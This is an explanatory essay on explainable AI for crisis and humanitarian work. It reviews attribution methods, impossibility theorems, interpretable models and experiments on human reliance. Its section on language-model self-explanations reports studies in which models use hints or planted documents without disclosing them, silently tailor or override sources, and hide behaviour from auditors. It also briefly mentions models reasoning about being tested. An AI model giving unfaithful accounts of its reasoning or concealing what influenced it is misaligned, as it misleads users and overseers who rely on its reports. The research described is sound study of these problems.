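An agency that compared two explanation tools would often find that they disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy pushing the model towards refusal and another showed it pushing the model away from refusal.

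Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions of the image with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement. Two other methods, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Methods tended to disagree more when the model was more complex or had more inputs.

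LIME's slopes and SHAP's credits measure different things, so they can differ and both be right. But users rarely know what the explanation they are given measures. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Duty officers, who usually have less experience with these methods, are unlikely to do better.

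*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. That would spare users the confusion of conflicting explanations, but methods can agree and still be wrong, so developers would still need to test whether the explanations describe the model correctly.

Even a single method can give conflicting explanations when developers retrain the model, as vendors do regularly. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. If two inputs carry much the same information, training can produce an equally good model that relies on either one, and chance determines which. A faithful ranking therefore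 has to change when the model switches from one input to the other. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

The wildfire models had such inputs, since air temperature and the two land surface temperatures tend to rise together. Which of the three ranks highest may be an accident of training. The finding that temperature matters is safer because it treats them as a group. Caraker and colleagues similarly recommend averaging the credits over 25 or more retrained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable inputs tied. However, the average describes the retrained models as a group, and an agency that runs one of them may still want to know about that one.

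### What the theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from error-free attributions produced by methods that are "complete" and "linear". In a complete method, the credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average, as the 70 points did. In a linear method, if the model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input receives the credit it would receive on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

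Suppose a model uses only river level, and its forecast is 80% at tonight's level of 3 metres and averages 10% over the baseline. Completeness then requires river level to get credit for the whole difference of 70 points. One such model's forecast might rise to 85% at 3.1 metres, while another's might fall to 75% because its training data came from a town that opens its floodgates at 3 metres. River level gets 70 points in both, so the officer can't tell from the credit whether another 10 centimetres would raise or lower the forecast.

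Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. A rule may use the credit alone to decide whether a model's forecast is rising or falling near the present value. The lowest rate at which any such rule correctly identifies rising models, added to its lowest rate for falling models, can't exceed 100%. A coin toss also achieves that total.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around its present value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the model belongs to a class flexible enough to behave one way near the present case and quite differently further away. Moderately sized neural networks are flexible enough, but straight-line formulas are not, and for them the credits do show the direction. The theorem describes the worst case, so models trained on real data may behave better.

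Bilodeau and colleagues tested that possibility on eight standard datasets with neural networks trained in the usual way. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. LIME and two simpler methods sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did better on images. They suggest running the model repeatedly with different input values instead. An officer who wants to know how another 10 centimetres would change the forecast can enter 3.1 metres and see the result, and a vendor could add a slider to make this easier.

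Günther and colleagues extend the argument to counterfactuals and other methods. They call an explanation informative if the models consistent with it form a less complex set than the models that were possible without it. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size, and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general. For example, a user who learns that the warning disappears when the river is 40 centimetres lower cannot infer whether it would also disappear at 35 or 45 centimetres lower, because the forecast could change sharply between these levels.

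Explanations become informative once the user knows that the model is simple or that its output cannot change abruptly. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose such properties or supply explanations that hold for a whole range of inputs. Their claim that current explanations are "meaningless" without this information seems too strong for practice, because the output of many trained models changes gradually over most of the input range, and a forecaster who has used a model for years may know where its output changes abruptly. But a practitioner with a new product lacks this knowledge and cannot get it from the explanation.

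### Credit in the model and causes in the world

Even when an attribution is faithful and the user fully understands it, it describes only the model's calculation, which may rely on factors that accompany a disaster without causing it. For example, a model that predicts hunger might rely heavily on recent food deliveries, because aid agencies send food where people are already short of it. An official who concluded from the attribution that deliveries cause hunger might cut them and make the hunger worse.

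In one of the wildfire study's neural networks, soil moisture readings lowered the predicted fire risk on average, while in the Transformer they raised it. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 87.0% and 87.5%. Each attribution can be faithful to its own model, but they can't both be right about how soil moisture affects fires.

For many decisions this does not matter. Vu and colleagues suggest that agencies could use early signals in the SHAP charts to send crews to high-risk areas in advance, which works as long as the forecast is right, whatever the reason. They also suggest controlled burns, which only make sense if removing vegetation lowers the risk. Other research provides good evidence that it does, but a SHAP chart can't show this.

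To learn what an intervention would do, researchers need an experiment or a method designed to separate causes from correlations, and such methods rely on their own assumptions. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) plots SHAP values for its forecasts and, as its title indicates, uses causal machine learning to find drivers that policy could change.

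### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, argued in a 2019 article that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Rudin called post hoc explanations "misleading and often wrong" (quoted in Günther et al.). If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. Rudin also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful quantities such as rainfall and river level, a carefully built simple model often does about as well as a black box.

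Later theoretical results mostly support the first part of this argument. SHAP recovers the true weights of a model that just adds up the effects of its inputs, but becomes unreliable as models grow more complex, so it works best on the models that are easiest to understand without it. One objection to Rudin is that an incomplete explanation need not be misleading. A counterfactual, for example, leaves out nearly everything about the model but is still true of the case at hand.

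Rudin's claim about accuracy is harder to settle. *Fine-grained prediction of food insecurity using news streams* (2021) gives a crisis example in its favour, a model that uses news articles and is simple to explain to policymakers. In three episodes, the model predicted a change in the official level of food insecurity that a baseline model without the news missed. This shows that an interpretable model can be useful, but not that it predicts as well as a black box would.

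Vu and colleagues take the opposite view, that the best models are often opaque and so need post hoc explanations. In *Towards XAI for Information Extraction on Online Media Data*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson likewise see the purpose of explainable AI in disaster management as making models understandable while keeping their high performance. In the Mediterranean data, the Transformer beat a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, by 87.5% to 77.2%. That is about 100 fewer mistakes in every 1,000 forecasts, a lot of accuracy to give up for readability if the gap is real. In California the gap was only 78.7% to 76.3%. Vu and colleagues count random forests among the interpretable models, but nobody can follow 100 trees at once, so the study did not test the kind of model Rudin has in mind.

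Photographs and text are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and no short formula can detect a collapsed roof in a photograph. Researchers are trying to build networks whose structure makes part of their calculation visible. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does this for image classification, and its heat maps changed greatly under Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attempts the same for text. A person still couldn't follow such a network's whole calculation, so these designs fall between interpretable models and black boxes.

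Correlated inputs are a problem for simple models too. Caraker and colleagues show that the problem is most extreme in the lasso, a method that keeps a formula short by dropping inputs it doesn't need. Given two rain gauges with similar readings, the lasso may keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily. A duty officer could read the formula correctly and still wrongly conclude that the dropped gauge is unrelated to floods.

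### Two rankings of Burkina Faso's communes

The comparison of vulnerability rankings in Burkina Faso is an unusual test of Rudin's argument, because nobody can say which ranking is more accurate. *Comparing hierarchical and inductive methods reveals fundamental differences in social vulnerability rankings* (Savelberg, Casali and colleagues, 2025) ranked 351 communes using 2020 data. INFORM, the readable index, averages its indicators in groups with equal weights. SoVI, the statistical method, condensed the same data into 15 components. SoVI's ten most vulnerable communes were in three regions, and many had large displaced populations. INFORM's ten were spread across the country and ranked high largely because of aid dependency and inequality.

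Savelberg and colleagues report that 75% of communes moved by more than 100 places between the two lists. This figure may partly reflect a calculation error, because two lists in random order would differ by that much for only about 51% of communes, and two measures of the same thing should agree more than random lists do. The general finding that the indices disagree is more secure, because *What is in an index?*, a study of New York City, also found large differences between vulnerability indices built in different ways.

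A post hoc explanation of SoVI would not help an aid official much. SHAP could accurately reproduce the index's weights, but the official would still have no reason to accept them.

Both indices allow a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another, and Savelberg and colleagues ask whether access to television helps a commune cope with an influx of displaced people. This trade-off is visible in INFORM's structure but hard to see in SoVI's components. With a flood model, an agency could accept some opacity for a better record of forecasts. A vulnerability ranking has no such record, so reading the reasoning behind it is one of the few checks available. The case for Rudin's preference for interpretable models is therefore strongest here, even though nobody can test the claim about accuracy.

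Savelberg and colleagues recommend comparing methods and varying their assumptions before allocating money. A commune near the top of both lists has a stronger claim to the money than one near the top of only one list. But both lists are based on the same data, so their agreement can't reveal a hardship that the indicators don't measure.

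## Can a language model explain its own answers?

Chatbots are the AI that practitioners most often report using, and they will give reasons for any answer if asked. The chatbot behind the mistaken hurricane graphic could probably have produced a justification for it. Unlike SHAP credits and heat maps, these explanations come from the same model that produced the answer, in prose that anyone can read.

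A language model writes by predicting the next word or part of a word from all the text so far, adding it to the text and repeating. If a user asks why it gave an answer, it writes the explanation in the same way, with the answer now part of the text. Nothing in this process forces the explanation to match the calculation that led to the answer. Because the model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, the explanation usually resembles what a person would say, so it is likely to be plausible whether or not it is faithful to that calculation.

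*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model now several generations old, added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation worked like a lookup table, with a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the explanation left out the stored pattern the model had used.

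*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) concludes that a language model's explanations of its own answers are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It adds that asking for an explanation may change the model's decision, so an analyst who asks for a ranking with reasons may get a different ranking than if they had asked for the ranking alone.

### One ranking and four kinds of reason

Suppose an analyst gives a chatbot twenty situation reports on a flood and asks it to summarise them and rank six districts by need. A situation report is a dated account from a named organisation of needs, figures and the response so far. The chatbot ranks the eastern district first, and it can support this ranking in four ways.

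| Kind of reason | What the analyst sees | What the analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given afterwards | "The east ranks first because it has the most displaced people" | Whether the reports confirm this, and whether it is a good reason |
| Reasoning text written before the answer | Several paragraphs comparing the districts | Whether the sums are right, and whether they count the same people twice |
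| Cited source | "12,000 people in the east lack safe water (report 14)" | Whether report 14 gives this figure for this district |
| Stated confidence | "I am 90% confident in the figure of 12,000" | Whether such figures are right about 90% of the time, if someone has kept a record |

An analyst can confirm that the east has the most displaced people, but that doesn't show that the model ranked the east first for that reason. The model might have favoured the east because its reports came first in the file or were the longest.

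### Testing whether the reasons are faithful

Usually nobody knows the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers add something to the prompt that changes some of the answers and check whether the explanation mentions it. In an early test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in the prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the position.

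Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, including its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and a block of invented metadata containing an answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a longer one is not necessarily more complete. Anthropic cautions that models could answer these quiz questions without writing anything down, and that on harder tasks they may have to mention the information they use.

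Results from 2026 are more varied. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the model acknowledged it in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Young also scored the same cases with three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points depending on the method.

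A rough keyword count in the same study found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though final answers are also much shorter and leave out most things. Many commercial chatbots show users only a summary of the reasoning text, so an analyst may never see the acknowledgement. Newer models do not necessarily reveal more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is less revealing than its predecessor's.

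In most of these tests, the hint was in the user's message. An analyst who uploads a folder of documents also needs to know whether something in the documents influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models in scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Information about someone's political or ethical leanings appeared either in the user's message or, in identical words, in a document returned by a software tool.

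All 15 models were less likely to disclose that they had tailored an answer when the information came from the document than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also disclosed tailoring less often when they had to infer the leaning from raw emails or notes. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between message and document in only seven of them. In some of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often tailored answers to the user's message without disclosing it.

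If the analyst's folder also contains an email from a head of mission who wants to expand the programme in the east, the chatbot might rank the east higher and give its displaced population as the reason. Gema and colleagues tested political and ethical leanings rather than humanitarian rankings, so the rates may not apply here, but the set-up is similar enough to justify removing such emails before uploading the folder.

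A model can also depart from the documents it is given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models that overrode a source they were supposed to follow. Sometimes their reasoning text included an argument that the source was misinformation, which reads like responsible caution, and sometimes it covered the document's structure without mentioning the change. If one of the twenty reports gave a surprisingly high cholera count, the model might tone it down in the summary, and a reader could discover this only by checking the report.

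In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Many reasoning texts that fail the hint test pass other tests of faithfulness, and in some models more than half do. Barez and colleagues accept that the test can overstate the problem but regard any notable amount of unfaithfulness as dangerous. Which factor is missing matters more to the analyst than what researchers call the omission. Leaving out the lookup table for 36 + 59 does no harm, but leaving out the head of mission's email could lead to aid going to the wrong district.

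### Do the reasons help predict what the model will do?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a more forgiving test. An observer sees a model's answer to one question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predicts its answer about a similar patient, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the observer's mistakes that the explanation removes:

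(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is the 9-point gain divided by the 30 points available, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide. However, the observers were also language models, and people might gain more or less.

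But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

An analyst might also ask the model what would have changed its answer. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested models' replies to this question on the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Analysts face this task when one camp appears in two reports under different spellings. Making the changes that the models named altered the answer in 63–81% of cases, compared with 82–100% for changes found by separate explanation methods.

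A more direct approach is to change the input and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that automates this. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 answers. To test whether the names "max" and "min" in the code were causing the mistake, the system changed them to "a" and "b". The mistake then appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

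An analyst with an ordinary chatbot can do the same on a small scale. If the east comes first in nine of ten runs with the email in the folder and in three of ten without it, the email probably influenced the ranking, whatever reasons the chatbot gives. Shuffling the reports would show whether their order matters. The analyst needs to repeat the runs because a chatbot's answers vary even when the input stays the same. This testing takes time and can only cover influences the analyst has thought of.

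### Tools that read a model's internal activations

Several new tools translate a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, into words or labelled concepts. They offer a possible alternative to asking the model to explain itself. Karvonen and colleagues gave three of these tools to an AI agent that had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from reading the prompt and response alone. The tools' output often mentioned both the edited feature and the resulting behaviour but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

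The same kinds of tools did help in earlier audits, where researchers had trained a model to hide some behaviour. That training leaves traces that ordinary behaviour does not. For now, the tools are mainly useful to AI companies and safety researchers, who investigate, for example, whether a model is reasoning about being tested without writing this down. The tools also require access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

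### Cited sources

A citation gives the analyst something outside the model to check a sentence against, though it doesn't explain why the model wrote the sentence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that do not exist from sources that exist but do not support the claim. If the model cited report 23, the error would be easy to spot because the analyst uploaded only twenty reports. If the model cites report 14 for its claim that 12,000 people lack safe water, but the report gives 1,200, the analyst has to open the report to find out. Report 14 might instead give 12,000 as the number of people affected by the flood, or the figure might have been right until report 19 revised it three days later.

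A missing source can do more damage. Suppose the summary says "Needs in the west are limited" and gives no report number. Perhaps no team has reached the west, so the reports contain no figures for it, and the model has treated the missing data as evidence of low need. The lowest-ranked district could then be the one in most trouble. Asking for the source of every statement, including statements that a district is coping, would expose this gap.

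*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations that 14 models gave when researching 130 questions on the web. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases. At those rates, a summary with 40 cited claims would contain about 9 to 24 that its sources do not support.

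The test was strict, since it counted a claim as a failure if the cited page left it uncertain and applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A language model did most of the judging, and companies have since released stronger models than those tested. Twenty uploaded reports are also probably easier to cite correctly than the open web. Still, the citations got worse as the models did more research. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Telling a chatbot to do more research may therefore produce a longer but less reliable list of sources.

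A draft can also look complete without proper sources. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 professional situation reports with 261 that two DeepSeek models wrote from tweets. For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, one automated judge rated the best set of drafts about as complete as the professional reports across 15 expected topics, although other judges rated the professional reports higher. But in the three disasters with the most data, the drafts contained only 5–11% of the official figures published the same day. They also stated their date and issuing organisation less often than the professional reports did.

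In a manual check, 24 of 25 sampled figures came from the tweets, so the models had invented few of them, but most of the official figures were not in the tweets. A chatbot given twenty official reports would have far better material, so the 5–11% does not apply to it. Kumar's advice to check a draft's figures, dates and sources rather than its headings still applies.

Even an accurate citation can point to an unreliable report. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models gave sources with impossible statistics about as much weight as sources with valid ones, and that writing out their reasoning first did not help. If report 14 stated that 130% of households had lost their homes, the chatbot might repeat the figure and cite the report correctly.

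Software can make these checks quicker. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system for ReliefWeb, the United Nations' online library of humanitarian reports. The system attaches the supporting passage to each finding, though the paper recommends human review as well. With an ordinary chatbot, the analyst can ask for the exact sentence behind each figure and search for it in the report. If the search finds nothing, the quotation is probably wrong. Even when the sentence is there, the analyst still has to read the lines around it to check which date and district the figure refers to.

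### Stated confidence

A chatbot that gives a confidence of 90% may not have calculated a probability. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the model generates the number as it does any other text, having learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations in which models were systematically overconfident and their stated confidence changed with the wording of the prompt.

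*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random but correctly states its chance of being right.

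Overconfidence can easily have this effect. On four-option questions, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.19. A model that is right 80% of the time but always states 99% scores 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.99², or about 0.20. The model is right far more often than the guesser, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user find the wrong answers.

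*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence hardly follows it. Developers may learn to connect the two. Until then, an analyst can treat low stated confidence as a reason to check a figure first, but high confidence is no reason to skip the check. Because a figure such as 12,000 people without safe water can be checked, an agency could record how often the figures a chatbot gives with 90% confidence are correct. It could not do this for the ranking itself, because need, like vulnerability, cannot be measured directly.

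## Do explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad?

In the standard experiment on this question, participants answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Researchers randomly assign each participant to see the advice with or without an explanation. Some experiments skip the first answer and compare only the two groups' final answers.

The selective user in the earlier example followed 70 of the 80 right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, making 82 right decisions. Suppose each recommendation now comes with an explanation, and the user follows 78 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. The user again makes 82 right decisions, 78 by accepting right advice and 4 by rejecting wrong advice. Under-reliance has fallen from 12.5% to 2.5%, but over-reliance has doubled from 40% to 80%. A researcher who counted only how often the user accepted the advice would see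 a rise from 78 to 94 and might conclude that the explanations worked.

Such persuasive explanations can raise or lower the score, depending on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right 95 times in 100 and the user's acceptance rates stayed the same, the explanations would raise the number of right decisions from about 86 to about 94. If it were right only 50 times, they would lower the number from about 74 to about 59, even though they affect the user in the same way. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, researchers have to compare how often users accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice, and see whether the gap widens. In this example it shrinks from 47.5 percentage points to 17.5.

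### Findings up to 2024

Several early studies reported that people made better decisions when they saw explanations. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that the AI in many such studies was much more accurate than the participants. Anything that made people follow it, including blind trust, would have improved their scores.

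Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by choosing tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well, such as judging a text's sentiment and answering logic questions. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had participants predict apartment prices with the help of a model. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), seeing how the model arrived at a price could make people less likely to notice its large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning and not on the apartment. This complicates Rudin's case for interpretable models, because a person who can follow a model's whole calculation has a faithful explanation but may still miss a wrong result.

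Schemmer and colleagues (2022) conducted a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, and found that AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations brought no detectable further improvement. A second meta-analysis, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), covered 106 experiments on people working with AI in general. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

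### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Language models can now write a fluent explanation for any answer, so researchers have repeated the experiment with this newer kind of explanation.

Mishra and colleagues recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria with experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs and specifications of each car, along with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw the model's written reasons.

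Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions and a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The explanations gave supporting facts and were not presented as descriptions of how the chatbot produced its answers.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by crediting effort rather than talent. GPT-4's advice was right 80% of the time.

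The table shows how often participants followed the advice without and with a written explanation.

| Task and participants | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices, car buyers | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| Factual questions, online participants | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Praise, trained tutors | 79.4% → 84.4% | 66.0% → 75.0% |
| Praise, online participants | 86.6% → 88.5% | 75.5% → 79.7% |

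Acceptance rose with explanations in every cell, though the rise for wrong advice about cars is small enough to be due to chance. In the praise task, the gap in acceptance between right and wrong advice narrowed for both groups. It widened for the factual questions, perhaps because participants already accepted 78% of the wrong answers without an explanation, leaving less room for a rise. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

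The car study is the most favourable to explanations. Participants who saw them made the right decision about 65% of the time, compared with about 62% for those who did not, and the difference was just statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues count this as better "appropriate reliance", which they measure as the share of right final decisions, but they caution that participants had not become better at telling right advice from wrong. Participants followed the AI a little more often, and its advice was usually right. Someone who always followed it would have scored 75%. The advice was right about two-thirds of the times that participants rejected it.

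As another form of transparency, the same experiment showed some participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its overall advice. When the two conclusions agreed, seeing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When they conflicted, seeing them made no difference. But the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the conclusions agreed or not. Both conclusions came from the same model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers. An official could likewise over-trust a damage map labelled "satellite and drone assessments agree" if one model had produced both assessments.

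In Kim and colleagues' study, an explanation also raised participants' confidence after a wrong answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted to ask the chatbot a follow-up question, which might have exposed the mistake, fell from 65% to 28%.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the AI's advice from that of the explanation. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which a missing picture completes a pattern. Students answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but increased when they saw the explanation. With so few students, the study could have missed a modest benefit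 from the explanation.

More persuasive writing does not seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to predict whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 67–76% of the time, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanation styles improved participants' accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase occurred when the AI was wrong.

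The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though the clock started only after the whole text had appeared. In the praise task, where the clock ran throughout, a written explanation raised the tutors' average time per question from 5.9 to 10.3 seconds without a significant gain in accuracy. A dispatcher, or an analyst with hundreds of labels, would notice a delay of a few seconds per answer, though it hardly matters for a single one.

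Over-reliance figures like those in the table can overstate the AI's influence. When Chen and colleagues showed no AI advice, tutors still gave the same wrong answer as the AI on 51.6% of the questions it got wrong, and online participants on 53.6%, because the questions were hard. Seeing the AI's answer alone raised the tutors' figure to 66.0%, and adding a written explanation raised it to 75.0%. So the advice and explanation together account for about 23 of the 75 points, and the rest are mistakes that tutors would probably have made anyway.

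### Explanations that made checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people ignore explanations when using them takes too much effort. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which could highlight a route to support its answer. The highlighted route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers on easy mazes, but on hard mazes, participants who saw it accepted fewer than those who saw only the AI's answer. Checking whether a highlighted route runs into a wall is much quicker than solving a hard maze. When the researchers made the explanation harder to use, its benefit shrank. Paying participants more for right answers also made them less likely to accept the AI's wrong ones.

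These results are consistent with people checking advice only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. Suppose an analyst expects one in five of a system's damage labels to be wrong, and catching a wrong one saves an engineer a wasted trip of 50 minutes. Checking a label then saves 0.2 × 50, or 10 minutes, on average. If a check takes 15 minutes, it makes sense to accept the label unchecked. An explanation that shortens the check to 12 minutes doesn't change that, but one that shortens it to 5 makes checking worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't reduce the effort of checking enough. In a reading-comprehension task, for example, working through the explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

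In Kim and colleagues' study, links to sources did more than explanations to help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Links alone raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers to 76.9%. A chatbot that gives both, as most now do, may therefore lose much of the benefit of its links.

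Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When the chatbot was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had clicked and 24.2% if they had not. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, the cited page often did not support the claim. A user who treats the presence of links as a sign of quality would be worse off with such citations.

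A visible flaw in an explanation can also help people reject a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' materials, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Rough division is enough to see that the share is about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. They therefore still accepted most of the wrong answers whose explanations had a visible flaw, and most explanations for wrong answers had no such flaw.

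The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments. Eighty science and engineering students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right 60% of the time. With the model's answer alone, students agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and correctly answered 27.5% of the questions it got wrong. With its explanation as well, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's 60%.

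In this experiment, unlike any in the earlier table, explanations helped whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. But each condition had only 20 students, and all of them answered the same ten questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Explanations written by human experts for the same questions helped much less, with an accuracy of 55.5%. In a similar experiment with 100 students on the visual puzzles, no form of explanation significantly improved on the AI's answer alone.

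### Does it matter whether users can verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that some explanations help and most do not because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They argue that how faithfully it describes the model is largely irrelevant to a person deciding about a single case, though it matters to an engineer looking for faults in the model.

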